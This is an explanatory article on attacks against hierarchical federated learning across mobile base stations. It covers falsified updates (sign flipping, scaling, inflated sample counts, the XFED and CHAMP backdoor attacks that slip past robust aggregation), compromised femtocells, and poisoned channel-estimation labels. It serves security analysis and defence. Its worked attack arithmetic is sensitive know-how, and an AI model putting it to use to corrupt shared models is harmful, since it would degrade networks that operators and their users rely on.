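# Malicious local models and poisoned client data in hierarchical federated learning across base stations

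## Hierarchical federated learning and where training happens

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate machines. Each machine trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the updated copy to a server, which merges the copies into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and the standard method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind. For example, a keyboard that predicts the next word learns best from what people actually type, but that includes passwords and private messages that should not be stored in a data centre.

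Hierarchical federated learning adds at least one layer of machines between devices, such as phones, vehicles and sensors, and the top server. In a mobile network, these machines are usually base stations. A small base station is a short-range radio station that serves nearby devices. The top server is either a macro base station, which covers a wide area, or a computer in the cloud. The small stations may merge their devices' models, train models themselves, or do both.

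Everything that goes into the merge affects the model that everyone gets back. An attacker can therefore send a false model upward or feed false samples to a correctly working trainer. Where the training happens determines which machines an attacker can use for each method.

### One training round

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training changes them in small steps to reduce the model's errors on a set of samples. The loss measures those errors, and its gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

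McMahan and colleagues call their method FederatedAveraging, or FedAvg. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the devices and sends each of them the current parameters. Each device splits its own samples into small batches, takes one step per batch, and usually goes through the whole set several times. Then it returns its new parameters, and the server averages them, counting each device in proportion to the data behind it:

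$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that device $k$ sends back, $n_k$ is the number of samples it trained on, and $n$ is the total over the $K$ participating devices. The next round starts from this average. Suppose three phones hold 100, 300 and 600 samples, and the phone with 100 samples returns 2 for one parameter while the other two return 1. The new value is 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.1. The server never sees the samples, so it must rely on the count each phone reports unless it has some other check.

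Averaging the parameters of separately trained models does not necessarily give a usable model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on a different set of 600 images. The averaged model was bad when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either original network. FedAvg therefore gives every device the same starting model in each round. In their simulations, it needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than synchronised gradient descent, the usual baseline.

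One person's phone is a poor sample of the population. Data are heterogeneous when their distribution differs between devices or stations (the papers say "non-IID", for not independent and identically distributed). Honest devices with heterogeneous data send back quite different models, so a server cannot take an unusual update as proof of an attack. The founding paper lists clients that send corrupted updates among the practical problems it does not treat. Its formula limits how much each device counts but not the numbers the device may send.

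### Why operators put base stations in between

When every phone sends its updates to one distant server, the server and its links become the bottleneck. In *Hybrid Hierarchical Federated Learning over 5G/NextG Wireless Networking*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) say the extra layer is needed because demand in large vehicle and sensor networks often exceeds what a single server can handle.

The usual two-tier method is a direct extension of FedAvg that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning*, named HierFAVG. Every device takes $\kappa_1$ training steps, after which its station merges the models in its cell and hands the result back. Once the station has done this $\kappa_2$ times, its model goes to the top server, which merges the models of all stations. Traffic to the top therefore flows once every $\kappa_1\kappa_2$ steps. Both merges weight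 by data:

$$w_{(n)} = \sum_{i \in C_n} \frac{N_i}{N_n}\, w_i \qquad\qquad w = \sum_{n} \frac{N_n}{N_{\text{total}}}\, w_{(n)}$$

$C_n$ is the set of devices under station $n$, $N_i$ is the number of samples on device $i$, and $N_n$ is the total number of samples under the station. If $\kappa_2 = 1$, the $N_n$ cancels and each device has weight $N_i/N_{\text{total}}$, as in flat FedAvg. With more merges at the station, the cells train separately for longer and their models drift apart, especially if their data differ. The top server receives only one merged model per station, not the individual devices' models.

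Abad, Ozfatura and colleagues (2019) instead use an unweighted average at both tiers in *Hierarchical Federated Learning Across Heterogeneous Cellular Networks*. This matches the weighted average only if devices hold equal amounts of data and cells hold equal numbers of devices. They assume that each cell has the same number of devices.

The main benefit of the hierarchy is speed. Abad and colleagues simulated a circular area with a radius of 750 metres, divided into seven hexagonal cells, each with a small station at its centre. The phones send gradients to their station at every step, and the stations send models to the macro station every two, four or six steps. Communication takes less time because shorter distances give a stronger signal and cells far enough apart can use the same frequencies. *Collaborative Learning over Wireless Networks* (2021) reports a speedup of 5 to 7 times over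 learning that the macro station runs directly. Both works assume that the link between the stations is 100 times faster than the phones' radio links, and much of the speedup depends on that assumption. Abad and colleagues' hierarchical runs reached 90.3% to 91.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 89.2% for the flat scheme. They attribute the flat scheme's lower score mainly to its downlink compression, so the figures are not evidence that the hierarchy itself improves accuracy.

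Liu and colleagues (2019) simulated 50 devices under five edge servers, with a delay to the cloud ten times the delay to the edge. They tested MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with all ten digits present under each server. Merging models at the edge ten times per cloud merge cut the time to reach 85% accuracy from 385.9 to 97.7 seconds. With only five digits under each server, the time fell from 405.5 to 148.4 seconds. On CIFAR-10 the time also more than halved, but the energy the devices used rose from about 7,100 to 13,100 joules because they transmitted much more often. The survey *Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Networks* (2019) reports that HierFAVG missed a target accuracy of 90% in some simulations with heterogeneous data, for instance when the data under the edge servers differed strongly from the overall data.

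Real networks are more complicated than a two-tier design. In *Hierarchical Federated Learning for Networked AI*, Azimi-Abarghouyi, Bennis and Tassiulas (2026) describe a six-layer network in which small base stations and drones sit below macro stations, with regional servers, satellites and the cloud above. They argue that a single intermediate layer should not be the default, since the layers differ in computing power, link quality and trustworthiness.

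Cells also overlap, so some devices can reach several stations. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues (2026), such a device sends its model to all of them, and each station divides the device's weight by the number of stations that receive the model, so its total weight stays the same. In simulation, training converged up to twice as fast when 15 of 57 devices had multiple links and two of the ten classes dominated each station's data. But if an attacker controls one of these devices, a single false update would enter several station models before the top server merges them.

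The last reason for using base stations is that many devices are too weak to train a model. A sensor or a cheap phone may hold useful data but lack the processing power to learn from it. Operators can leave such devices out or move some or all of the training to a base station, which gives three different layouts.

### Device training

In the layout closest to the original idea of federated learning, devices do all the training and keep their training samples, while base stations merge the results. HierFAVG and the scheme of Abad and colleagues both work this way. Each device sends a gradient or a set of parameters over the radio link and gets back a merged gradient or model. Each station sends its merged model over the backhaul, the link that joins the stations to the rest of the network, and receives the global model.

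Over the 1 MHz radio channel that Liu and colleagues (2019) assume, a neural network with 21,840 parameters takes about an eighth of a second to upload, and one with 5.85 million takes 33 seconds. To shorten uploads, Abad and colleagues have each phone send only the largest 1% of the entries in its gradient. The phone adds the rest to later gradients, so it eventually sends them too.

The network itself can use this layout for channel estimation. Walls, weather and movement distort a radio signal, and the receiver has to work out the distortion before it can read the message. To make this possible, the transmitter includes pilot signals, whose original form the receiver knows. A model can learn to estimate a description of the channel, called channel state information, from the received pilots. In *Federated Learning for Channel Estimation in Conventional and RIS-Assisted Massive MIMO* (2020),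 each user trains such a model on its own data and the base station merges the updates. That system has a single tier, but a macro station could merge the results of several such cells in the same way.

The merging node need not belong to the operator. *Hierarchical Federated Learning with Privacy* (Chandrasekaran, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) allows it to be an edge base station or a device elected by its neighbours, and places possible adversaries at both levels. These adversaries follow the protocol and only try to infer other people's data, so the paper's results concern privacy. An adversary at the merging node can also falsify the training, because a node that merges forty models can replace them all with one fabricated model.

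### Station training

Here the small base stations do the training and the devices merely supply samples. Fang, Han and Schotten (2024), in *Robust Federated Learning for Wireless Networks*, study this layout for channel estimation. Each small station caches samples from nearby phones, pairs of a pilot signal and the matching channel state information, and uses them to fine-tune a model that has already had some training. The macro station merges the results by FedAvg:

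$$w_g = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{l_n}{\sum_{m} l_m}\, w_n$$

This is the same rule as before, with stations in place of phones, and $l_n$ is the number of samples in station $n$'s cache. The simulation has 1,000 phones, ten small stations and one macro station, with about 200 samples in each cache. The samples come from a 5G channel simulator, not a live network.

They give two reasons for moving training to the base stations. First, it is hard to synchronize a large and varied set of phones, especially phones with little computing power. Second, the high-frequency channels they consider change quickly, due to weather and other factors, so the model needs frequent and reliable updates. They cite Abad and colleagues as precedent, but in that paper the phones compute the gradients and the small stations only merge them, so it is an example of training on devices.

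The radio link now carries samples upward, and a phone can contribute without ever holding a model. The backhaul carries model parameters in both directions. Fang and colleagues argue that because models travel only between small and macro stations, dedicated links can largely prevent their interception. The radio link has no such protection in their account, and an attacker there could use rogue phones or sit between honest phones and the station.

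The layout also weakens the original promise of privacy. Samples leave the phone, although they go no further than the nearest station. Learning is federated only between the stations, which never pool their caches.

Some base stations can train without uploads from phones. In *Federated Learning for 5G Base Station Traffic Forecasting* (2022), base stations train on their own records of network traffic, and a third party merges the parameters. Phones can influence this training data only through the traffic they generate, so an outsider who wanted to poison it would have to fake traffic or gain access to the records.

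### Joint training

In the remaining layout, both phones and base stations train, partly because base stations have idle computing power while phones have too little. Two designs of this kind, "semi-federated learning" and "hybrid federated and centralized learning", divide the work differently.

Semi-federated learning splits the data of every device. In the version of Zheng, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-Federated Learning*, a device collects new samples in each round, keeps some of them to compute a local gradient, and uploads the others to the base station. It disguises the uploads first. It blends each sample with another that has a different label and adds random noise:

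$$\bar{x} = \varpi x + (1-\varpi)x' + \text{noise}$$

The labels get the same treatment, with the same mixing ratio $\varpi$, a number between 0 and 1. The base station draws a training set from all the disguised samples it has accumulated and computes a gradient of its own, $g^c$. It then combines this with the merged gradient of the devices, $g^f$:

$$g = \frac{N_f}{N_f+N_c}\, g^f + \frac{N_c}{N_f+N_c}\, g^c$$

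$N_f$ is the number of samples that the devices trained on in that round, and $N_c$ is the number that the base station used. If the devices keep 900 samples and the station trains on 100, the uploaded samples determine a tenth of the step. The radio link carries gradients and samples at the same time, and the gradients add up in the air, so the station receives their sum. In simulation, the method's accuracy on MNIST was up to 3.2% higher than that of competing schemes.

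*Improving Convergence for Semi-Federated Learning* (Zheng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) points out that blending protects privacy only to a limited extent. In its method, devices run the samples through the first layers of the network and upload the intermediate outputs, which the base station uses to train the later layers. The first layers learn only from the devices' gradients, so falsified intermediate outputs can directly change only the later layers, while a falsified gradient can change the whole network.

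Hybrid federated and centralized learning divides devices according to what their hardware can do. In *Hybrid Federated and Centralized Learning* (Elbir, 2020), capable devices compute gradients locally, while weak ones send their datasets to the server, which computes the gradients for them. A later version, *A Hybrid Architecture for Federated and Centralized Learning* (Elbir, Coleri and colleagues, 2021), uses whole models and merges them with the FedAvg weights, whether a device or the server trained them. Capable devices exchange parameters with the server in every round, while weak devices send their data in one piece or in blocks and receive nothing back during training.

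When some devices train and the rest upload their data, traffic falls between that of full uploading and that of full local training. For a simulated task with MNIST and ten devices, Elbir and colleagues counted about 47,000 transmission blocks when every device uploads its data and about 8,500 when every device trains. In later simulations, where half of the devices could train, accuracy was up to 20% higher than with federated learning alone, and traffic was half that of full uploading, with a 2% loss in accuracy. They acknowledge that the design gives less privacy and recommend it for data that are not personal, such as measurements of the radio channel.

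An attacker who controls a capable device can falsify its model, and the server has to rely on the sample count the device reports. A weak device sends samples rather than a model, so the attacker has no model to falsify and the server can count the samples itself.

All of these joint designs have a single base station or server and no macro tier. The published results do not cover placing such a design under a macro station, though the base station could send its combined model up the backhaul as in the other layouts.

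### Malicious local models and poisoned data

Fang and colleagues divide the threats to federated channel estimation into malicious local models and poisoned data. A malicious local model is an update that its sender has falsified, regardless of the data on the sender's machine. Poisoned data are false samples that mislead a trainer that follows the protocol, so the trainer runs the training correctly and accurately reports what it learned from them.

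Much of the literature similarly distinguishes model poisoning from data poisoning, but attributes both to a hostile client. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) describes data poisoning as an indirect way of manipulating the gradients of a local update and model poisoning as a direct one. This view fits device training well, since the same person may control the phone, its data and its update. It fits station training less well, because the false samples come from phones or the radio link, while the training runs on the operator's own equipment, which nobody has tampered with.

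Fang and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker takes over a base station, so they treat poisoned data as the realistic threat when stations train. This is their judgement, and they do not measure it. They add that the two classes of attack overlap, because enough hostile phones around one station can do about as much harm as a malicious local model.

Attacks of either class can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack is meant to lower the shared model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack is meant to cause particular errors while leaving the model's other predictions unchanged. It is called a backdoor attack if the errors appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small sticker on a road sign.

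Theorists often assume nothing about the attacker's method. They call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, including nonsense or a message coordinated with other attackers. A defence that works in this worst case also works against milder behaviour, as long as its other assumptions hold. Usage varies, though, and *FLAegis* (2025) applies the term to hostile clients that use either data poisoning or model poisoning. When these clients poison models, they can see the updates of other hostile clients but not those of honest ones.

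The best-known family of defences, called robust aggregation, replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. The simplest example is the coordinate-wise median, where the server takes the middle of the values it has received for each parameter. If five stations report 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50 for some parameter, the average is 10.8 and the median is 1.0. Fang and colleagues call the rule FedMedian when a server applies it to federated models. The median ignores dataset sizes. It can also discard useful updates from honest stations, which is a real drawback when the data are heterogeneous, because an honest station may well be the outlier.

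The table below compares the layouts by the nodes an attacker might use. It assumes an honest top server, because a hostile one could replace the global model. Samples that an attacker alters on the radio link are listed under the base station that receives them.

| Layout | Node | Can a false model enter here? | Can false data enter here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device training | Device | Yes, as the update it sends | Yes, among the samples it trains on |
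| Device training | Small base station | Yes, as the merged model it passes up or down | No, it holds no training samples |
| Station training | Device | No, it sends no model | Yes, as the samples it uploads |
| Station training | Small base station | Yes, if an attacker controls the station | Yes, through its cache or its own records |
| Joint training, semi-federated | Device | Yes, as the gradient it sends | Yes, among the samples it keeps and those it uploads |
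| Joint training, hybrid | Capable device | Yes, as the update it sends | Yes, among the samples it trains on |
| Joint training, hybrid | Weak device | No, the server trains for it | Yes, as the dataset it uploads |
| Joint training, both designs | Base station that trains and merges | Yes, if an attacker controls the station | Yes, through the uploads |

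## Malicious local models: how a device or base station sends a false update

A malicious trainer can send any update, because the server receives only a list of numbers and cannot check how they were produced. The trainer may train normally and then alter the result, or not train at all. Someone who only supplies false data has less control, because an honest trainer computes real gradients from the false samples, mixes them with other samples, and takes steps of the usual size.

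An attacker can falsify a phone's update without owning the phone. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack in which malware spreads across Android phones, detects when a phone takes part in federated learning, and changes the update between training and sending. An attacker who controlled a base station's software could also change updates there.

### What a malicious trainer controls

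A trainer that sends its own update can choose every number in it. It receives the new global model at the start of each round, so it can estimate whether its last update had any effect and adjust the next one. A phone that only uploads samples to a station may never receive the model, and without it the phone doesn't get this feedback.

Under FedAvg, the trainer can also lie about how much data it has. If ten stations cache 200 samples each, about as many as in the simulation by Fang and colleagues, each station has a tenth of the weight. If one of them reports 1,800 samples, the total becomes 3,600 and that station's weight rises to a half. A data supplier can also raise a station's weight, but only by sending it more samples. When Fang and colleagues placed the attackers around a single station, the extra samples gave its model more weight, which made the attack considerably stronger.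 A server can prevent both by giving all stations equal weight, but it then ignores real differences in how much data they have.

The advantage of controlling the update, rather than only the training data, depends on the attacker's aim and the server's defences. Mouri and colleagues, citing earlier work, consider data poisoning only minimally effective at lowering a model's overall accuracy, but it can work very well for backdoors. McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, simulated ten clients, one of which trained on falsified pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small images of clothing. With plain FedAvg, the backdoor worked on 99% of the test images that contained the trigger. The same data poisoning almost never worked against several robust aggregation rules, where the attacker needed control of the update itself.

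### Sign flipping and scaling

These attacks are easiest to describe by the change each sender proposes to the current global model. In sign flipping, the attacker computes an honest change and sends its negative. Suppose nine of ten equally weighted senders are honest and propose the same change $\Delta$. If the attacker sends $-\Delta$, the average change is $0.8\Delta$, so training slows down but continues. The attacker has to send $-9\Delta$ to stop it, and a larger negative multiple moves the model backwards.

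An attacker can also aim for a specific model, such as one with a backdoor. If the attacker wants the average to equal a chosen model $x$, it has to send

$$m = 10x - \sum_{k=1}^{9} w_k \approx w_t + 10\,(x - w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the current global model and the $w_k$ are the nine honest models. The approximation holds when the honest models stay close to $w_t$, as they tend to do late in training. The attacker can then multiply the change it wants by ten without seeing the honest models.

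For example, suppose one parameter is 1.0, the nine honest senders all return 1.0, and the attacker wants 1.2. The attacker must send 3.0, because (9 × 1.0 + 3.0) / 10 = 1.2. If the honest senders return 1.01 instead, the result is 1.209, still close to the target. In general, a sender with a share $p$ of the total weight must multiply the change it wants by $1/p$. A station that has raised its weight to a half by overstating its sample count only needs to double the change, so it sends 1.4 instead of 3.0.

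Amplified updates are unusually large, so the server can counter them by shrinking any proposed change longer than some limit $C$ to that length. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. One of ten equal senders can then move the average by at most $C/10$. With a limit of 0.3 in the example above, the server cuts the attacker's change from 2.0 to 0.3, and the parameter ends up at 1.03 instead of 1.2.

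The limit reduces the damage per round but does not eliminate it. It has to be loose enough for honest updates, so an attacker can send the largest permitted change every round. At 0.03 per round, the parameter would reach the target of 1.2 in seven rounds if the honest senders did not correct the error, though in practice their training will often pull it back. The limit also does not stop a sender from lying about its sample count. If the false count gives it half of the total weight, the same capped change moves the parameter by 0.15 in one round.

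### Small deviations that pass as normal

Honest updates differ from each other, so a robust aggregation rule has to tolerate some variation. An attacker can try to do damage with false updates that stay within the tolerated range.

Most earlier attacks assumed that hostile clients share information with each other to learn what range is normal. Mouri and colleagues consider this impractical because such attacks typically need about a fifth of all clients, which means coordinating 200,000 devices in a system of a million phones. In their attack, XFED, each hostile client works alone and does not know which rule the server uses. It computes an honest update from its own data and adds a push in the opposite direction. It bases the size of the push on how much the global model has changed from one round to the next. They argue that after enough rounds, this change is about as large as the differences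 between honest clients' models, which the attacker cannot see.

In tests of the XFED attack with 20% hostile clients, accuracy on MNIST fell from 95% to 14% under plain FedAvg, not much better than guessing. It also fell to about 14% under SignGuard and FLAME, two defences designed to filter out hostile updates. The coordinate-wise median was much more effective, limiting the drop to 82% from 95%. In a larger test with 50,000 simulated clients, 500 of which took part in each round, XFED again did more damage than the other attacks in almost all cases.

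The most consistent defence was FLTrust, which lost about 7 percentage points on MNIST. Its server computes a reference update from a small trusted dataset and checks whether the clients' updates point in a similar direction. Mouri and colleagues object that storing such data on the server violates a basic principle of federated learning. This objection seems weaker for channel estimation, since an operator could record trusted measurements with its own equipment instead of using customers' data.

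McGaughey and colleagues designed an attack called CHAMP, which plants a backdoor and uses the global model as feedback. The hostile client trains its model to learn the backdoor while staying close to the last global model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{distance}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the weight given to closeness. In each round, the client feeds pictures with the trigger into the new global model and estimates from the output whether the model contains the backdoor. If it does, the client lowers $\alpha$, and its next update carries more of the backdoor. Otherwise, the client raises $\alpha$ so that its next update looks more normal.

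In these simulations, one client in ten was hostile, and the trigger was a white square of three by three pixels in the corner of the image. On CIFAR-10, when the server used a rule called Krum, ordinary data poisoning worked on 3% of the images with the trigger, and CHAMP worked on all of them. Krum selects the single update closest to its neighbours, so a hostile update becomes the entire global model if it is selected. Against Multi-Krum, which combines several selected updates, the success rate was 1% for ordinary data poisoning and 83% for CHAMP. The median again did better, with the success rate rising only from 18% to 29%. On Fashion-MNIST, CHAMP was slightly less successful against the median than ordinary data poisoning, at 20% compared with 24%.

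These results use whichever of three distance measures worked best against each rule, a choice an attacker could not make without knowing the rule. With the Huber loss as the measure, CHAMP succeeded 100% of the time against Krum and 83% against Multi-Krum, but with cosine similarity it succeeded only about 2% of the time against either.

Both simulations used a single server, so they do not show how the attacks would work with base stations between the clients and the server. The numbers of attackers are still plausible for station training. In a network of ten stations, CHAMP's setting corresponds to one hostile station and XFED's to two. McGaughey and colleagues also argue that differences between honest clients make an attacker harder to detect, but their tests gave all clients similarly distributed data and so did not measure this effect.

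### Devices, training stations and merging stations

What the top server can find out about a false update depends on who falsified it.

If a device sends a false update to an honest station, the station can compare it with the other updates from the cell, unless the devices' signals combine over the air so that the station receives only their sum. In either case, the top server receives only the cell's merged model. It may detect that this model is unusual, but it cannot identify the device responsible or determine whether the station is at fault. If it rejects the model, it also discards the honest devices' updates.

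If a station falsifies a model it trained itself, the top server receives the false model directly. The server can compare it with other stations' models or test it on its own data. But the server cannot see the station's cache, so it cannot easily tell why a model is unusual. The station may have falsified the model, it may have trained the model correctly on poisoned samples, or it may serve an area where radio signals behave differently.

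A base station that merges device models can receive honest updates and send a false result to the top server. It can leave out some devices, count others twice, overstate the number of samples, or make up the whole result. The merged model contains no record of what went into it, so the top server cannot recalculate the average. Suppose four devices with equal amounts of data return 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for a parameter. The correct merge is 1.0. The top server may notice if the station reports 3.0, because that is far from what the other stations sent, but 1.1 would look like the result from a cell with slightly different data. The top server would need the device models, or a trustworthy summary of them, to find the error.

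Device-level defences that run on the station do not help in this case, because the attacker controls the software that applies them. The station can also send false models down to its devices. If a HierFAVG station merges ten times for each cloud merge, its devices train from nine merged models that the top server never receives. A hostile station could therefore mislead its devices for several rounds, or give them one model and the top server another.

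### How likely is a compromised base station?

Whether Fang and colleagues are right that attackers are unlikely to take over a base station depends largely on the kind of station.

Conventional base stations usually stand inside an operator's secured perimeter and connect to the core network over dedicated links. Femtocells, the router-sized base stations that operators use to improve coverage in homes and offices, are much more exposed. They typically connect over the public internet through an encrypted tunnel, so security arguments that rely on dedicated links do not apply to them.

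Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Cell, Big Risk*, checked four commercial 4G femtocells for five common weaknesses and found at least two in each. In all four, an attacker with physical access could extract login credentials from the memory chip, and other devices shared those credentials. The core network continues to trust a femtocell after an attacker takes it over, and the attacker can monitor and modify nearly all of its users' traffic. Operators are supposed to check where a femtocell is, but the check on one device relied only on its internet address. The researchers moved this femtocell about 1,000 kilometres and got it to connect by routing its traffic through a server in the original region.

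Yang and colleagues also scanned the internet and found 86,108 suspected femtocells, and they were highly confident about 52,768 of them. A visible device is not necessarily easy to break into, and only 1,598 had open management interfaces. However, 185 devices matched a tested model whose credentials can be recovered and used to log in remotely. Yang and colleagues expect similar problems with 5G femtocells, which nobody had yet deployed commercially, because their security requirements largely follow those for 4G. After receiving the results, 3GPP, the body that sets mobile network standards, approved a study on improving 5G femtocell security.

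The largest group in the scan was 52,538 devices in South Korea, almost all on Korea Telecom's (KT's) network. Attackers had already exploited KT's femtocells by then. According to the country's privacy regulator, PIPC (2026), they copied authentication credentials from lost KT femtocells into their own equipment, which KT's network accepted. They had access from October 2024 to September 2025. Phones connected to the rogue femtocells, which let the attackers intercept the codes that confirm mobile payments. The regulator found that the identifiers of 16,647 subscribers had leaked and that 368 people had suffered fraudulent payments totalling about 240 million won. It fined KT about 54 billion won.

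The attack required little access to genuine equipment. All of KT's femtocells used the same certificate, so anyone who copied it once could connect a rogue device, according to interim government findings from November 2025 reported in Asia Business Daily's *KT Knew of 43 Malware-Infected Servers but Failed to Report*. The certificate was valid for ten years, and KT did not block connections from foreign internet addresses. According to Asia Business Daily's *KT Completes Micro-Payment Hacking Probe*, KT's own investigation identified 20 illegal femtocell IDs but linked only one to suspected payment fraud.

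None of this is evidence that anyone has poisoned a model. The KT attackers were after payment codes, and the regulator's findings concern intercepted traffic and personal data, not machine learning. The attackers also impersonated base stations and did not need to take over ones in use. To poison a federated model, they would also have had to get into the training system, either through its software or by using the same credentials if it accepted them, and then send updates that the top server did not reject.

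Still, the case shows that an operator can mistake an attacker's equipment for its own base stations for almost a year. Assuming that stations are honest may be reasonable for well-protected sites, but it is not safe for femtocells. Most femtocells probably have too little computing power to train a large model, but merging models takes far less, so a femtocell could plausibly serve as a merging station.

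Under the UK government's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice*, a small cell could count as a "Security Critical Function" if its failure would significantly affect the capacity or coverage of a material part of the network. The change log for the *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) lists this example as an addition. The code also tells operators to assume that attackers may already have compromised some components undetected, but it applies this principle to the systems that oversee and control critical functions, not to every small cell.

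The regulations behind the code require operators to take appropriate and proportionate measures to stop a security compromise in one part of a network from affecting other parts. Federated learning makes this harder because a false update from one station can affect every other station through the global model.

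## Poisoned client data: how false samples reach a base station's training set

An attacker who cannot get into a base station may still be able to influence the station's model by supplying false samples through rogue phones or the radio link.

In a 2022 draft of *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)*, a working group at the standards body 3GPP warned that an adversary could use this route into the network, because data from phones train models that then control it. The draft covers models that save energy, balance load and manage the handover of phones between cells. It leaves countermeasures to whoever builds the models, because the effect of false data depends on the algorithm. However, an attacker may not know which algorithm the network uses or be able to tell whether the attack is working.

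### Learning to estimate a radio channel

Fang and colleagues' example, channel estimation, shows what a false sample looks like in practice. A 5G transmission fills a grid whose rows are narrow frequency bands, called subcarriers, and whose columns are short time intervals. At each point of the grid the receiver gets

$$r = h\,s + \text{noise}$$

Here $s$ is the value sent, $r$ is the value received, and $h$ describes how the radio path changed it. At the pilot positions, the receiver already knows $s$, so it can estimate $h$ by dividing $r$ by $s$. Everywhere else, it has to infer $h$ from the pilots before it can recover the data by dividing $r$ by that estimate. Suppose the true $h$ and the received value are both 0.5. The correct estimate gives 1, the value sent, but an estimate of −0.5 gives −1.

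Interpolating between the pilots is the simplest way to fill the gaps. *Deep Learning-Based Channel Estimation* (Soltani, Pourahmadi and colleagues, 2018) instead treats the pilots as a low-resolution image of the channel and uses neural networks to sharpen it. Fang and colleagues generated their samples with a published example of this approach, MathWorks' *Deep Learning Data Synthesis for 5G Channel Estimation*. Each grid has 612 subcarriers and 14 time intervals, or 8,568 points. The values are complex, so the network processes their real and imaginary parts as separate images.

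A training sample pairs the received pilots with a label, the true channel at every point. Training minimizes the mean squared error between the network's estimate and the label. MathWorks trained its network on 16,384 examples. Fang and colleagues used 200 for the initial training, and each station then fine-tuned the model on about 200 more. A few dozen false samples therefore make up a large share of a station's cache.

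The MathWorks simulator supplies the exact channel, but a real network has to measure it. The example models the downlink, where the phone is the receiver, so the station depends on the phone's report for the label. The station can sometimes check that report against the phone's own transmissions, if the uplink and downlink use the same frequencies.

Channel estimation is still mainly a research example. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025) lists beam management, positioning and compression of channel state information among the uses of AI that 3GPP has studied for the radio interface.

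### From one phone to the global model

A rogue phone could send its station genuine pilots labeled with a false channel. The station would then store the pair in its cache alongside samples from honest phones. In Fang and colleagues' setup, if the cache holds fewer than 200 samples, the station adds some from the initial training set.

The station then trains in batches of 64. If a fifth of the cache is false, an average batch contains about 13 false samples, which pull the gradient away from the direction given by the other 51. The simulation settings list 100 passes through the data, so each false sample is used many times. At the end of the round, the macro station merges the ten models and returns the result to every station, including those with no attackers nearby. These stations estimate channels with the affected model and start their next round of training from it.

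An attacker who intercepts traffic between a phone and a station can get the same false pair into the cache without controlling any phone. Fang and colleagues add that drones could carry attack equipment within range of most or all stations, which would otherwise take a lot of resources.

A later draft, 3GPP's *Study on Security for Core Network Enhanced Support for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), warns that tampering with phone data in transit can lower the quality of training data. It proposes that the network authenticate the phone, encrypt the data and protect it against alteration and replay. The draft concerns data that phones send to a collection point in the core network, but the same measures would suit uploads to a base station. They would stop most interceptors, but not a phone with a valid subscription that reports a false measurement, because the network would protect the false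 report in the same way as a true one.

When devices do the training, a hostile device can make every sample in its training set false and choose how long to train on them. Honest data from other phones can't counteract the false samples until the station merges the devices' models. In *Analysis of deep learning under adversarial attacks in hierarchical federated learning* (Alqattan, Snasel and colleagues, 2025), attacks of this kind produce discrepancies between models at the edge-server level, which further merging carries upward.

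An honest device can send false data too, if someone else has corrupted its sensor or its labels. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) simulates an attacker who flips labels at selected nodes in a vehicle network, with a probability between 25% and 100%. The attacker picks the nodes that classified best before the attack, although a real attacker might not know which nodes those are. The errors spread from these nodes over several hops as the nodes exchanged models.

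A corrupted honest device passes every identity check, and its owner has no reason to suspect anything. An operator who blocks the device also loses its good data and does not remove the cause of the corruption. If a station has only an odd sample to go on, it cannot easily distinguish a corrupted honest device from a rogue phone or an interceptor.

### Outdated, identical and reversed channel data

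Fang and colleagues study three ways to falsify the labels. In the outdated mode, the attacker reports old, unaltered channel measurements. In the identical mode, which they call collusion, all attackers report the same channel. In the reverse mode, the attacker mirrors each value of the true channel around the mean, so high values become low and vice versa.

To send outdated data, an interceptor has to store earlier reports and send them later. To send identical data, it can replace every report with the same one, so it needs no knowledge of the channel. To send reversed data, it has to know the current channel precisely and process each report before passing it on. A rogue phone can do this more easily because it can measure its own channel and reverse the result.

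To predict the damage, Fang and colleagues use a simplified model that multiplies its input $x$ by a parameter $w$. With $A$ samples, labels $y$ and a step size $\eta$, one training step changes the parameter by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{2\eta}{A}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{A} x_\alpha\,(w x_\alpha - y_\alpha)$$

The term in brackets is the model's error on one sample. Training settles where the sum is zero. If a share $p$ of the samples has false labels $y'$ and the correct parameter is $w^{*}$, that point is

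$$w = (1-p)\,w^{*} + p\,\frac{\overline{x y'}}{\overline{x^2}}$$

where the bars denote averages and the false samples have the same kind of inputs as the authentic ones. The last fraction is the parameter that the false samples alone would teach.

Suppose the correct parameter is 1, inputs and labels average zero, and 20% of the samples in the cache are false. If the false samples have their labels' signs reversed, training on them alone would give a parameter of −1, and training on the whole cache gives 0.6. Each reversed sample counteracts the authentic ones whatever its input is, and more varied data does not help.

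Identical labels pull the parameter in a consistent direction only if the inputs are similar. When the inputs vary around zero, the pulls cancel out and the parameter settles at 0.8. If all the inputs are close to 1, the attacker can do more damage by choosing an extreme label. A label of −4 would bring the parameter down to zero but would also be easy to spot.

Outdated labels do little damage because a channel usually resembles its recent past. If the correlation between old and current values is 0.9, the parameter settles at 0.98. In a fast-changing channel, the correlation would be weaker and the damage greater.

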